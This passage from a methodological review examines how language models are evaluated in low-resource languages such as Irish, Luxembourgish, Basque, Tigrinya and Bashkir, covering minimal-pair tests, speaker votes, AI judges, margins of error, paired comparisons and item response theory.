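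One possible reason is that the base models got plain text, while the post-trained models got the same sentences inside chat formatting, where an isolated newspaper sentence is unusual. This is unlikely to explain everything, because Jumelet and colleagues had also found lower scores after post-training, and trying different chat formats did not help for Gemma 3. Post-training does seem to change the probabilities, but it is still unknown how much that change affects the text an assistant writes.

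Introducing the test sentence by naming its language raised the post-trained models' average by 1.8 points when the introduction was in English and 2.3 points when it was in the tested language. Chen and Jumelet found that the gain from the native introduction was largest for languages with little text, and they take this as a sign of hidden grammatical knowledge. But they measured that gain against no introduction, and on average most of it comes from telling the model which language to expect. Writing the introduction in that language adds only half a point, and Gemma 4 did better with the English version. Another model wrote the native introductions, so some may contain mistakes. The grammar question itself was always in English, so the study does not show whether models would answer it better in Basque or Welsh.

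### When probability and questions disagree

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the post-trained scores without an introduction:

| Model | By probability | By question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6% | 54.8% |

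Gemma 4 ranks fifth when models are scored by probability and first when they are scored by their answers to questions. Llama 3 nearly matches Gemma 3 on one of these measures but is 17 points behind on the other.

Hu and colleagues defend using probability to test grammar instead of asking models for judgments. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must know what "grammatical" means and answer questions truthfully. A model trained on the same text with that word removed would know the language equally well but fail the test. In their view, asking therefore systematically underestimates what models know.

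Hu and colleagues cite critics who object that people can judge a single sentence without seeing an incorrect version beside it. These critics argue that if probability reflected grammar, a cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. One of them, Roni Katzir, calls the distinction between likely and grammatical "entirely foreign" to language models. Hu and colleagues reply that they expect no cut-off, because a correct sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an incorrect one with a common message. They tested this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the probabilities of good and bad sentences overlapped heavily, but within a pair, the difference in probability tracked the difference in people's ratings.

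Hu and colleagues have the more convincing argument for small models and base models. Llama 3 answers the question correctly only 57% of the time but gives the right sentence the higher probability 79% of the time, so its answers would be a poor guide to its grammar. The case is weaker for recent assistants. Gemma 4 can evidently answer the question, and its answers are more accurate than its probabilities. Testers often have to rely on the question anyway, because companies seldom release the probabilities that their commercial models give to whole sentences. They can at least ask it about English pairs first. If a model fails in English, it has a problem with the question itself, so its failure in Irish is little evidence that its Irish is poor.

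### Irish pairs and Irish speakers

MultiBLiMP has only 28 Irish pairs, so McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,020 by hand for *Irish-BLiMP*. Three fluent speakers worked from grammar books and covered 11 areas of grammar. One pair contrasts *An labhraíonn tú Gaeilge?* ("Do you speak Irish?") with the same question beginning with *Ar*, which is wrong in the present tense.

Three native speakers then took the test and averaged 90.1%. GPT-5 scored 73.5%, and the seven open models averaged about 51%, no better than guessing. McGiff and colleagues conclude that the test is easy for people and that models rely on surface patterns rather than internalised rules of Irish.

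The scores don't establish that much, because every model had to answer A or B. For open models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two letters, not of the two sentences. Llama 4 Scout scored 47.2% without examples but 68.7% after five solved examples. Five examples can't teach much Irish grammar, so the model must already have had considerable ability that the plain question did not reveal. GPT-5's score rose to 81.1% with examples. The researchers had also turned reasoning off or down to a minimum. Scoring the open models by sentence probability would show how much the question format lowers their scores.

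The human scores can also be used to check the answer key. McGiff and colleagues report 77% agreement between the three speakers and take this as confirmation that the pairs are unambiguous. If 77% is the share of pairs on which all three agreed, they split on about 232 pairs. Altogether, they made about 303 choices that the key counts as wrong. Each split pair includes at least one of these, which leaves about 71 that must come from pairs where at least two speakers preferred the sentence the key counts as wrong. There are between 24 such pairs, if all three speakers preferred that sentence each time, and 71, if only two did.

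That is 2% to 7% of the test. Some of these choices may be mistakes, but the key follows the official written standard, and speakers of a dialect may legitimately disagree with it. This hardly affects the comparison with a model that scores 51%, but it would matter for one that scores 90%, which might differ from the speakers only on pairs where the key is debatable.

### A test made from a Luxembourgish grammar book

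Minimal pairs show whether a model prefers the correct form, but not whether it can connect that form with a rule. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Grasp The Grammar?*, tried to test both. GPT-5 extracted 673 points of grammar from a description of Luxembourgish and wrote 2,040 example sentences with English translations. The researchers then gave 13 models four tasks:

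1. Choose which of two rules a sentence illustrates.
2. Identify sentences that illustrate a given rule.
3. Choose the two rules, out of four, that a short paragraph illustrates.
4. Choose the correct sentence of a minimal pair, with the relevant rule supplied.

They also had the models translate from English into Luxembourgish and scored the translations with spBLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

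| Model | Translation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.3 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.5 | 88% | 95% | 84% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning version | 18.5 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.7 | 88% | 59% | 43% | 51% |

The smallest Llama could hardly translate a sentence into Luxembourgish, yet it matched the 70B version on the first task. That task supplies the English translation, so a model can probably spot a relative clause or a comparative in the English without reading the Luxembourgish.

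On the minimal pairs, most models scored close to chance. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of weak grammar, but the pairs are doubtful. GPT-5 wrote the sentences and got only 61% right, although it did much better on the official Luxembourgish exams. When volunteers checked a sample of 50 to 100 sentences, 98% illustrated the intended rule, but about 32% broke the rule for dropping a final *n*. Li and colleagues still counted these as correct because the sentences were meant to test other rules. A model that knew Luxembourgish well could therefore find mistakes in both halves of a pair. Some sentences are also unnatural. One printed example is meant to say that a friendly dog wags its tail, but the verb, *drécken*, means "press".

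The averages published by Li and colleagues suggest a closer link between translation and grammatical understanding than the weak positive correlation they report. They conclude from that weak correlation that a good translator need not understand grammar. Across the 13 models, however, the correlation between the translation score and the minimal-pair score is about 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). GPT-5 has an unfair advantage in translation because it wrote the reference translations for well over half of the sentences. Without it, the correlation is about 0.60. That figure is imprecise because there are so few models, and both scores tend to rise with a model's general ability. Still, the data give little reason to think that translation and grammar are nearly unrelated.

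The errors with final *n* also illustrate the gap between recognising a correct form and writing one. A model might choose the correct form in an exam but still leave the *n* in when it writes its own sentence. Minimal-pair scores can't rule this out, because the tester writes both sentences.

### Questions about words and languages

MultiBLiMP doesn't cover Tigrinya, a language with about nine or ten million speakers, mostly in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. *LLM Probe* (Teklehaymanot, Gebremariam and Nejdl, 2026) presents a test built from a dictionary and other printed sources. The test has 7,234 English–Tigrinya entries, mostly single words, which linguists labelled with part of speech, gender and number. Two linguists labelled 500 entries independently and agreed on the part of speech for 94.6% of them. Models have to name the part of speech, list the grammatical features, translate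 the entry, and match English words to Tigrinya ones.

The entries are valuable, but the scores for eight small, older models are hard to interpret. On word matching, five models scored 100% and the other three scored less than 1%. The prompt already contains both the English word and its Tigrinya translation, so a model mostly has to copy them in the required format, and a perfect score isn't evidence that the model knows any Tigrinya.

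The models scored between 73% and 80% on parts of speech. However, in a breakdown of the errors for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, only 324 of 504 answers (64%) were correct, which is below the lowest score for any model. The remaining word classes would have to be much easier to make up the difference. Naming a word's class also requires metalinguistic knowledge, as does much of the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark. The entries could support a more direct test of grammar because they include masculine and feminine forms of the same noun, which a linguist could place in sentences to make minimal pairs.

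*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* covers far more languages but is even further from testing whether a model can use them. It turns the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database that linguists compiled from published descriptions, into multiple-choice questions in English. One question is whether a given language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". The benchmark has 192 kinds of question and covers 2,660 languages, although the atlas records only some features of each language.

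GPT-4o answered 36.7% correctly, Llama 3.3 70B 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B 24.6%, while guessing would score 23.4%. Always giving the most common answer for each feature would score 53.9%. Finding the most common answers requires the answer key, but the comparison still shows how little information the models had about individual languages. Most of these languages have almost no digital text. In a sample of 100 better-described languages, the size of a language's Wikipedia was the best predictor of a model's accuracy.

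These scores may be useful to a linguist who wants help describing an endangered language, but they are a poor measure of language ability. GPT-4o writes English fluently but answered only 69.8% of the questions about English correctly. Its score of 25.4% for Maricopa, a language of Arizona, shows that it knows little about Maricopa grammar. It probably can't write Maricopa either, but confirming that would require a test in Maricopa.

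## Whether test scores predict what speakers see

If a test accurately measures how well models handle Basque, the models with higher scores should also give answers that Basque speakers prefer. Researchers check this with a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by test score with their order by speaker preference. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Few researchers have done this for low-resource languages, because it requires many speakers to read many answers.

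### A vote among Basque speakers

Sainz and colleagues ran a 14-day public vote and collected 12,890 preferences from about 1,680 people. Participants typed a request, read answers from two models, and chose the better one or declared a tie, judging content and language quality separately. If the two verdicts conflicted, they also said which answer was better overall. Anyone who spoke Basque could take part, but most votes came from people with a university degree and high or native proficiency. Some people voted carelessly to win prizes for activity, and the researchers banned those they found.

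A statistical model turned the votes into scores averaging about 1,000. Ignoring ties, a 100-point lead means winning 56% of comparisons according to the formula in the paper, or 64% on the chess-rating scale that the scores are meant to resemble.

Speakers compared 21 models. Three were much stronger than the rest: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer Latxa model, the Basque-trained Llama 3.1 70B. The other 18 were all versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Thirteen of these had trained on a collection of 4.3 million Basque documents. The remaining five had not, though four of them had trained on instructions translated into Basque.

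Models' average scores on the Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, for content, for language and overall. Sainz and colleagues report that the link was strongest for EusProficiency, EusTrivia, EusExams and BertaQA, all of which are native tests. Average scores on English tests had only a weak link with the votes, which could be due to chance, and average scores on Spanish tests had none. The published scores of the 21 models give these correlations for individual Basque tests:

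| Test | Content | Original language | Votes on language | Votes on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusProficiency | C1 language exam | Basque | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BertaQA, local half | Trivia about the Basque Country | Basque | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| EusTrivia | General knowledge | Basque | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| EusExams | Exams for public-service jobs | Basque | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| EusReading | Long reading passages | Basque | 0.79 | 0.83 |
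| MGSM | Mathematics problems | English | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| MMLU, selection | School and university knowledge | English | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Belebele | Short reading passages | English | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The strongest evidence for native questions comes from the two reading tests. Both require a model to understand a Basque passage, but scores on the native test match the votes much better. The original Llama 3.1 8B shows why the translated test, Belebele, does worse. The model ranked 12th of 21 on Belebele but last in the vote on language, 142 points behind the next model. It could evidently follow a short Basque text, but speakers thought it wrote Basque badly. It also ranked last on EusProficiency.

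The low figure for MMLU is weaker evidence against translation. Judging by the scores, this selection has only about 270 questions, so luck can easily move a model's score by three points. The 18 small models all scored between 50% and 57%, so their order on this test is largely random. The mathematics problems are also translated, and they predicted the votes about as well as the native reading test did.

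### Trivia predicted the votes too

EusProficiency tests language ability and EusTrivia tests knowledge, yet they predicted the votes on language almost equally well. The local half of BertaQA did as well as EusProficiency. Sainz and colleagues found similar correlations when models answered the local BertaQA questions in English, so even a test in English can predict which models Basque speakers will prefer. They suggest this is because participants often asked about Basque culture. Another likely reason is that models learn local facts and the language from the same Basque text.

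These results therefore favour native questions over most of the translated ones, but they give no reason to prefer questions about language to questions about facts. The votes could hardly have shown such a preference, because the rankings for language and content are nearly the same (rank correlation 0.95), so any test that predicts one will also predict the other. Training on Basque text probably improved both language and content, and voters who like an answer's content may also rate its language generously.

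Minimal pairs, the most direct test of grammar, predicted speakers' votes less well than the exam did. Sainz and colleagues ran a Basque set called BL2MP on every model except GPT-4o and Claude. Across those 19 models, BL2MP scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the votes on language, compared with 0.82 for EusProficiency. The 14 models trained on the Basque documents all scored between 90% and 93%, so the test could barely separate them, although speakers saw clear differences between them.

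### Similar exam scores, different votes

Claude scored 13.6 points higher than the Basque-trained 70B model on EusProficiency, but speakers' votes gave the two models nearly equal ratings for language quality (1082 and 1083, each with a margin of error of about 12 points). This may be because the C1 exam covers rare words and fine distinctions that seldom come up in ordinary answers. Training on Basque text may also have improved the 70B model's writing more than its ability to answer exam questions, but the votes aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

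Claude also beat GPT-4o on every Basque test given to both, but speakers preferred GPT-4o overall, by 1188 to 1153. The tests identified the best three of the 21 models but ranked them in the wrong order.

The opposite happened with two of the small models, which started from the same version of Llama and trained on the same Basque documents. Only one also trained on English instructions. They scored 52.1% and 52.8% on EusProficiency. For language quality, speakers rated the model without the instructions 974 and the model with them 1036, and the overall gap was almost 100 points. Sainz and colleagues think the instructions kept the model from losing its ability to respond to requests. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure that ability, but people notice its loss when they talk to the model.

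The most informative comparison is missing because the vote did not include the original Llama 3.1 70B. EusProficiency ranks that model below the small Basque-trained one, while translated MMLU ranks it above, so the two tests predict opposite preferences among speakers. The original 8B model did poorly in the vote, which suggests that the EusProficiency prediction might have been right. But the 70B model is much more capable, and speakers might have forgiven some bad Basque in an answer with better content.

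### How combining groups distorts a correlation

The high Basque correlations come mostly from differences between three groups of models: the three strong ones, the 13 small ones that had trained on the Basque documents, and the five that had not. The groups rank in the same order on EusProficiency and in the votes on language, with no overlap. If the order within each group were random in both rankings, the correlation would still average about 0.75, only somewhat below the actual 0.86.

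Among the 13 small models trained on the documents, the correlation between EusProficiency and the votes on language is only 0.45, which could be chance with so few models. It rises to 0.69 without the one model that wasn't trained on instructions. EusTrivia also separates the three groups perfectly, which explains why it did as well as EusProficiency. Someone choosing between an ordinary small model and one trained on Basque can rely on either test, but a developer comparing two versions of the same Basque model has much less reason to trust them.

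In Luxembourgish, combining groups had the opposite effect. Lothritz and Cabot compared the exam scores of their 45 models with how well the same models wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not one of the 45, marked the grammar and spelling of the texts and how well they matched the content. The table gives ordinary correlations, which measure how closely the scores follow a straight line:

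| Writing task and criterion | Small (22 models) | Medium (15) | Large (8) | All 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, grammar | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Descriptions, content | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Headlines, grammar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Headlines, content | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Across all the models, exam scores correlate only weakly with writing quality (0.27 to 0.39). Within a size group the correlation is usually much higher. The medium-sized models cause the difference. They scored far below chance on the exams, probably because the marking program rejected most of their replies, but many of them wrote well. Mistral Large, for example, scored under 8% on the exams and 0.82 out of 1 for the grammar of its headlines, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77% and 0.54. Combining the medium-sized models with the others hides the trend within each group, where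 models with higher exam scores tend to write better.

Lothritz and Cabot conclude that exam scores can predict to some degree how well a model writes, except for the medium-sized models. If rejected replies are the cause, correcting this might considerably raise the correlation for all 45 models.

The figures for the large models are very uncertain because there are only eight of them. The near-zero correlation for headline grammar is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.75, and the 0.78 for description grammar with a true value from 0.17 to 0.96. The difference between headlines and descriptions may therefore be due to chance. Users are most likely to choose among the large models, and the study doesn't establish whether the ones with better exam results write better headlines.

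A further weakness is that no Luxembourgish speaker scored the texts. Lothritz and Cabot chose Claude as the judge after checking that it could do the tasks itself with few spelling mistakes. They ran the marking three times because such scores vary. Some varied a lot, such as the 0.24, 0.77 and 0.65 that Mistral 7B's descriptions received for grammar. Averaging three runs reduces this random variation but does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

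### Chinese, where a native test did better

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* ranks 30 models on tests in five languages that have plenty of text: Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. It compares each test's ranking with the one from votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

In Chinese, the rank correlation with the votes was 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of questions from Chinese exams. It was 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for the Chinese part of Global MMLU. According to the study, this is evidence that tests need to be local, because translated ones miss details of language and culture that affect people's judgements.

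This evidence comes from one native test in one language, and with 30 models each figure is imprecise. The true correlation for CMMLU could plausibly be between about 0.43 and 0.84. CMMLU tests knowledge, so its result supports using native questions in general, but not testing language ability in particular.

Other results in the same study make it doubtful that translation explains MMLU's lower correlations. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.85 for ARC, a set of school science questions, and MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. Google Translate produced both the ARC questions and one of the MMLU versions. In Chinese, machine-translated ARC reached 0.82, well above the native CMMLU. HellaSwag, another machine-translated test, reached 0.68 to 0.81 in the other four languages, although Thellmann and colleagues found more errors in DeepL's translations of HellaSwag than of any other test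 they audited.

The study suggests that reasoning depends little on the language and is little affected by poor translation. That may be true, but it also means that a test can predict votes without measuring what the voters wanted from the model. In samples of real requests, 30% to 45% were for writing and only 3% to 7% were about mathematics. Mathematics scores probably predict the votes because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at most things. MGSM therefore has high predictive validity for these votes but would have poor construct validity as a test of Chinese.

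Chinese is not a low-resource language, which limits how far the study's findings apply to Basque or Swahili. Most well-known models read and write Chinese well, so differences in reasoning and helpfulness can decide the votes. When many models write a language badly, the quality of their writing has more influence on the votes. Among the Basque models, the original Llama 8B came joint tenth on MGSM, but speakers ranked it last by a wide margin.

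### Translation quality as a stand-in

Most languages have neither a good test nor enough voters. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a model's translation quality as a first estimate of its ability in a language. This needs only sentences with reference translations, which exist for about 200 languages.

The researchers had 14 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, translate English sentences into many languages, and scored the translations with seven automatic measures. They then compared each model's translation scores with its scores on nine multilingual tests. For Phi-4, the model they present in most detail, the median correlation between translation scores and test scores was 0.91 using the best measure and 0.79 using BLEU, an older measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference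 translation.

These figures compare languages within one model. They show that if Phi-4 translates better into Swahili than into Yoruba, it probably also does better on Swahili tests. The Basque votes measured which of two models is better in the same language, and these figures don't show that. Translation and test scores also both depend on how much text in each language the model trained on, so we should expect a high correlation even if translating and answering questions need quite different skills.

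The paper also compares translation scores with scores on other tests, not with speakers' opinions, and some of those tests have a lot in common with the translation task. One of the highest correlations, 0.94 across 115 languages, was with Belebele, whose passages come from FLORES-200, one of the sets the models had to translate. The lowest, a median of 0.62, was with INCLUDE, whose exam questions were written in each language. Translation quality therefore predicted scores on native questions less well than scores on most of the translated ones.

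Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation only for screening, to find languages where a model is likely to fail and proper tests are needed. This seems reasonable, since a model that can't translate simple sentences into a language is unlikely to write it well. But the automatic measures that correlated best with the tests are models trained on people's ratings of translations. Issaka and colleagues warn that these measures may be biased in languages that are rare in their training data, which are also the languages with the fewest alternatives.

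### AI judges in place of speakers

Another way to avoid recruiting speakers is to have a language model judge the answers, as Lothritz and Cabot did. Early studies in English reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. In a low-resource language, though, the judge may have the same weaknesses as the models it judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that results were inconsistent, and that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and commonly relied on only one.

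Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, compared AI judges' ratings with those of native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. They adapted six models to Bashkir and had them write short texts. Three open models, run locally, rated 126 of the texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language. Three native speakers rated a random sample of 100 texts in the same way and agreed well with one another.

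Across the 100 texts, the rank correlation between the AI judges and the speakers was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness of the language it was 0.16, which is too low to rule out chance. The averages for each model show what went wrong:

| Model that wrote the texts | Grammar, AI judges | Grammar, speakers | Language, AI judges | Language, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite 8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
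| Mistral 7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

On grammar, the judges were much more useful for ranking the models than a correlation of 0.46 suggests. Many of their errors on single texts cancelled out in the averages, and they ranked the six models in the same order as the speakers did, except for GPT-2 base and DistilGPT2, which the speakers rated almost equally. But the judges greatly understated the gaps between models. They put YandexGPT only 0.06 points ahead of Mistral, compared with 0.82 for the speakers.

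Averaging did not help on correctness of the language. The judges rated GPT-2 base highest, while the speakers ranked it fifth and clearly favoured YandexGPT. The judges agreed with the speakers that GPT-2 medium was the worst. Only 27% of the tokens it wrote were Bashkir, so the judges may have noticed that much of the text was in another language without being able to tell good Bashkir from bad.

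Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that AI judges can reproduce speakers' ratings of grammar and coherence, but that judging correctness still requires native speakers. The evidence covers only Bashkir, and some of the models contributed only about ten texts to the speakers' sample. A leading commercial model might also judge Bashkir better than the open models in this study. Still, the results show that a judge can be useful on one criterion but useless on another, so a good overall match with human ratings doesn't establish that it is reliable on each criterion.

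This matters for the Luxembourgish correlations, since grammar and spelling were half of what Claude marked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably a better judge of Luxembourgish than small open models are of Bashkir, but the study has no speaker ratings to confirm this. Having three people rate 100 of the headlines and descriptions would show how far to trust Claude's marks.

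## What a small hand-built test can and cannot show

Tests that people write or check by hand tend to be small. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark has 135 questions about Swahili, and only six questions in the Luxembourgish exams are about words unique to the language. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) found that most public multilingual tests of open-ended tasks, such as chat and summarising, have fewer than 500 prompts per language. Careful writing can keep out bad questions, but a score on a short test still depends a good deal on which questions it happens to include.

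### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. A model's true score is what it would get on the whole supply, and its score on the test differs from this by luck. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 135 questions, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/135), or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about ±6.7 points, so the true score could plausibly be between 73% and 87%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions, or 540.

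The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers every question correctly, it gives a margin of zero, even on a test of three questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of three to 100 questions with known true scores. On the 100-question tests, the 95% margin contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples.

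The choice between the usual formula and the Wilson interval hardly matters for a score of 80% on 135 questions, where the Wilson interval is 72.5% to 85.9%. It matters more for GPT-5.4, which scored 97.8% on the Swahili questions. The usual formula gives a range of 95.3% to an impossible 100.3% for its true score, while the Wilson interval is 93.7% to 99.2%.

These margins account only for chance in the choice of questions, not for a faulty answer key or questions that test the wrong thing. They are approximate for the Swahili test because a script selected its questions partly by how well they separated ten models, rather than at random.

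### Comparing two models

Most people want to know which of two models is better, and this takes more questions than scoring one model, because luck affects both scores. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions, which for the usual settings is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*d*²

The lead to detect is *d*, and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, or 80% power. If the models' accuracies are 80% and 85% and their results are independent, *V* is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.2875, and detecting the difference takes about 900 questions.

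Comparing the models question by question, known as pairing, requires fewer questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and pairing removes this shared variation. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the result. If they disagree on 15% of questions, *V* falls to 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and about 460 questions are enough. If their errors were independent, models with these two scores would disagree on 29% of questions.

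The table applies these formulas to some of the tests in earlier sections. The last two columns give the smallest lead over a model that scores 80% that each test has an 80% chance of detecting. The paired figures are again based on 15% disagreement.

| Test | Questions | Margin at 80% | Lead, unpaired | Lead, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, Swahili | 135 | 6.7 points | 11.7 points | 9.1 points |
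| EusReading | 352 | 4.2 points | 7.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Luxembourgish exams | 630 | 3.1 points | 5.9 points | 4.3 points |
| EusProficiency | 5,169 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |

Suppose that two models disagree on 21 of the 135 Swahili questions, and that one answers 14 of these correctly and the other answers seven. The first model leads by five percentage points, but 21 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 19% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. This probability is called the *p*-value, and researchers usually want it below 5% before they call a difference significant.

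A paired comparison of models requires each model's result on every question, but most papers publish only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the full results.

Asking each question several times can also help, but only if a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In Miller's worked example, which uses assumed figures, a test of 198 questions can detect a lead of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. For a small language, running a model again is far cheaper than commissioning more questions.

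### Six questions about Luxembourgish words

Lothritz and Cabot sorted their exam questions into 19 types. The smallest has six questions, all on words unique to Luxembourgish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three of them right. If another model got all six, the difference of three questions would appear in a table as 100% against 50%, which looks decisive.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of such a result if the models are equally good. Together they gave nine right answers and three wrong ones. If luck alone decided which answers were wrong, the chance that all three were Claude's would be 20/220, or 9%. The chance that all three came from the same model is twice that, so *p* is about 0.18.

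Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is conservative on small samples, but a paired test doesn't find a significant difference here either. The models disagree on three questions, and the same model is right each time. If the two models were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same model 25% of the time. With six questions, a paired test can reach significance only if one model gets all of them right and the other gets none.

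A reader who looks for differences across all 19 types also risks finding some that are due to chance. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that false alarms accumulate when researchers compare models on many languages and tests. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good models. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for 20 comparisons.

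### Questions that share a passage or a book

A model that misunderstands a reading passage may get several questions about it wrong at once, so those questions are not separate pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results within a group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. If EusReading's 352 questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the test would be as informative as about 185 unrelated questions. The margin of error on GPT-4 Turbo's score of 75.9% would grow from 4.5 to 6.2 points.

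In real tests, the correlation between questions in the same group varies widely. Miller found that, for Anthropic models, allowing for these groups raised the standard error by 10% on one English reading test (RACE-H) and tripled it on another (DROP), which implies correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, EusReading's 352 questions would give only as much precision as 64 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Its 2,500 problems gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones, so an average over many languages is less precise than one over the same number of independent questions.

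Questions from the same source can be related in the same way. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems generated from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, 95% intervals calculated without accounting for the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

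All the language questions in Zhang and colleagues' Mongolian test come from one course book, so the results cannot show how scores would differ with another book. Questions from a single source, however many there are, cannot give more information than 1/*ρ* unrelated questions, where *ρ* is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. In Qiu's other main example, programming tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was only about 0.034. If textbooks differed as little as those projects, the 677 fill-the-gap questions would give about as much information as 28 questions from different books. The margin of error on GPT-4 Turbo's 72.5% would then be about 16 points instead of 3.4.

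That correlation comes from software, and the correlation for textbooks could be higher or lower. The 3.4-point margin is correct for predicting scores on other sentences from the same book. Comparisons between models are also less affected, since an easy book raises every model's score. Still, a 600-question test would be better with 60 questions from each of ten books than with all 600 from one. One author's habits can have the same effect as one book. A single researcher turned the open Luxembourgish questions into multiple-choice ones, so any habit in choosing wrong options would affect all of them.

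### Item response theory

Instead of writing more questions, test-makers can choose more informative ones. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates the properties of questions and test-takers from a grid of right and wrong answers. In the version used by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

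Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If discrimination is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below it has a 12% chance. If discrimination is 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, so the question barely distinguishes the two models.

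The information a question provides about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is largest when *P* is 50%. At 98%, the question provides only about a thirteenth as much information. Hofmann and colleagues estimated the properties of questions in six English benchmarks from the results of 102 models, then gave each new model questions suited to its ability. On MMLU, this produced steadier scores than a random selection with fifty times as many questions, and better predicted models' ranks on a related test. Many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so the method also helps find faulty questions.

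Small languages rarely have enough data for this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that human tests often have thousands of takers, while tests of language models have many more questions and far fewer takers. Lelièvre and colleagues used a panel of ten models to select Swahili questions. If seven of ten models get a question right, the 95% margin of error on that 70% is about 28 percentage points, so even the question's difficulty is uncertain.

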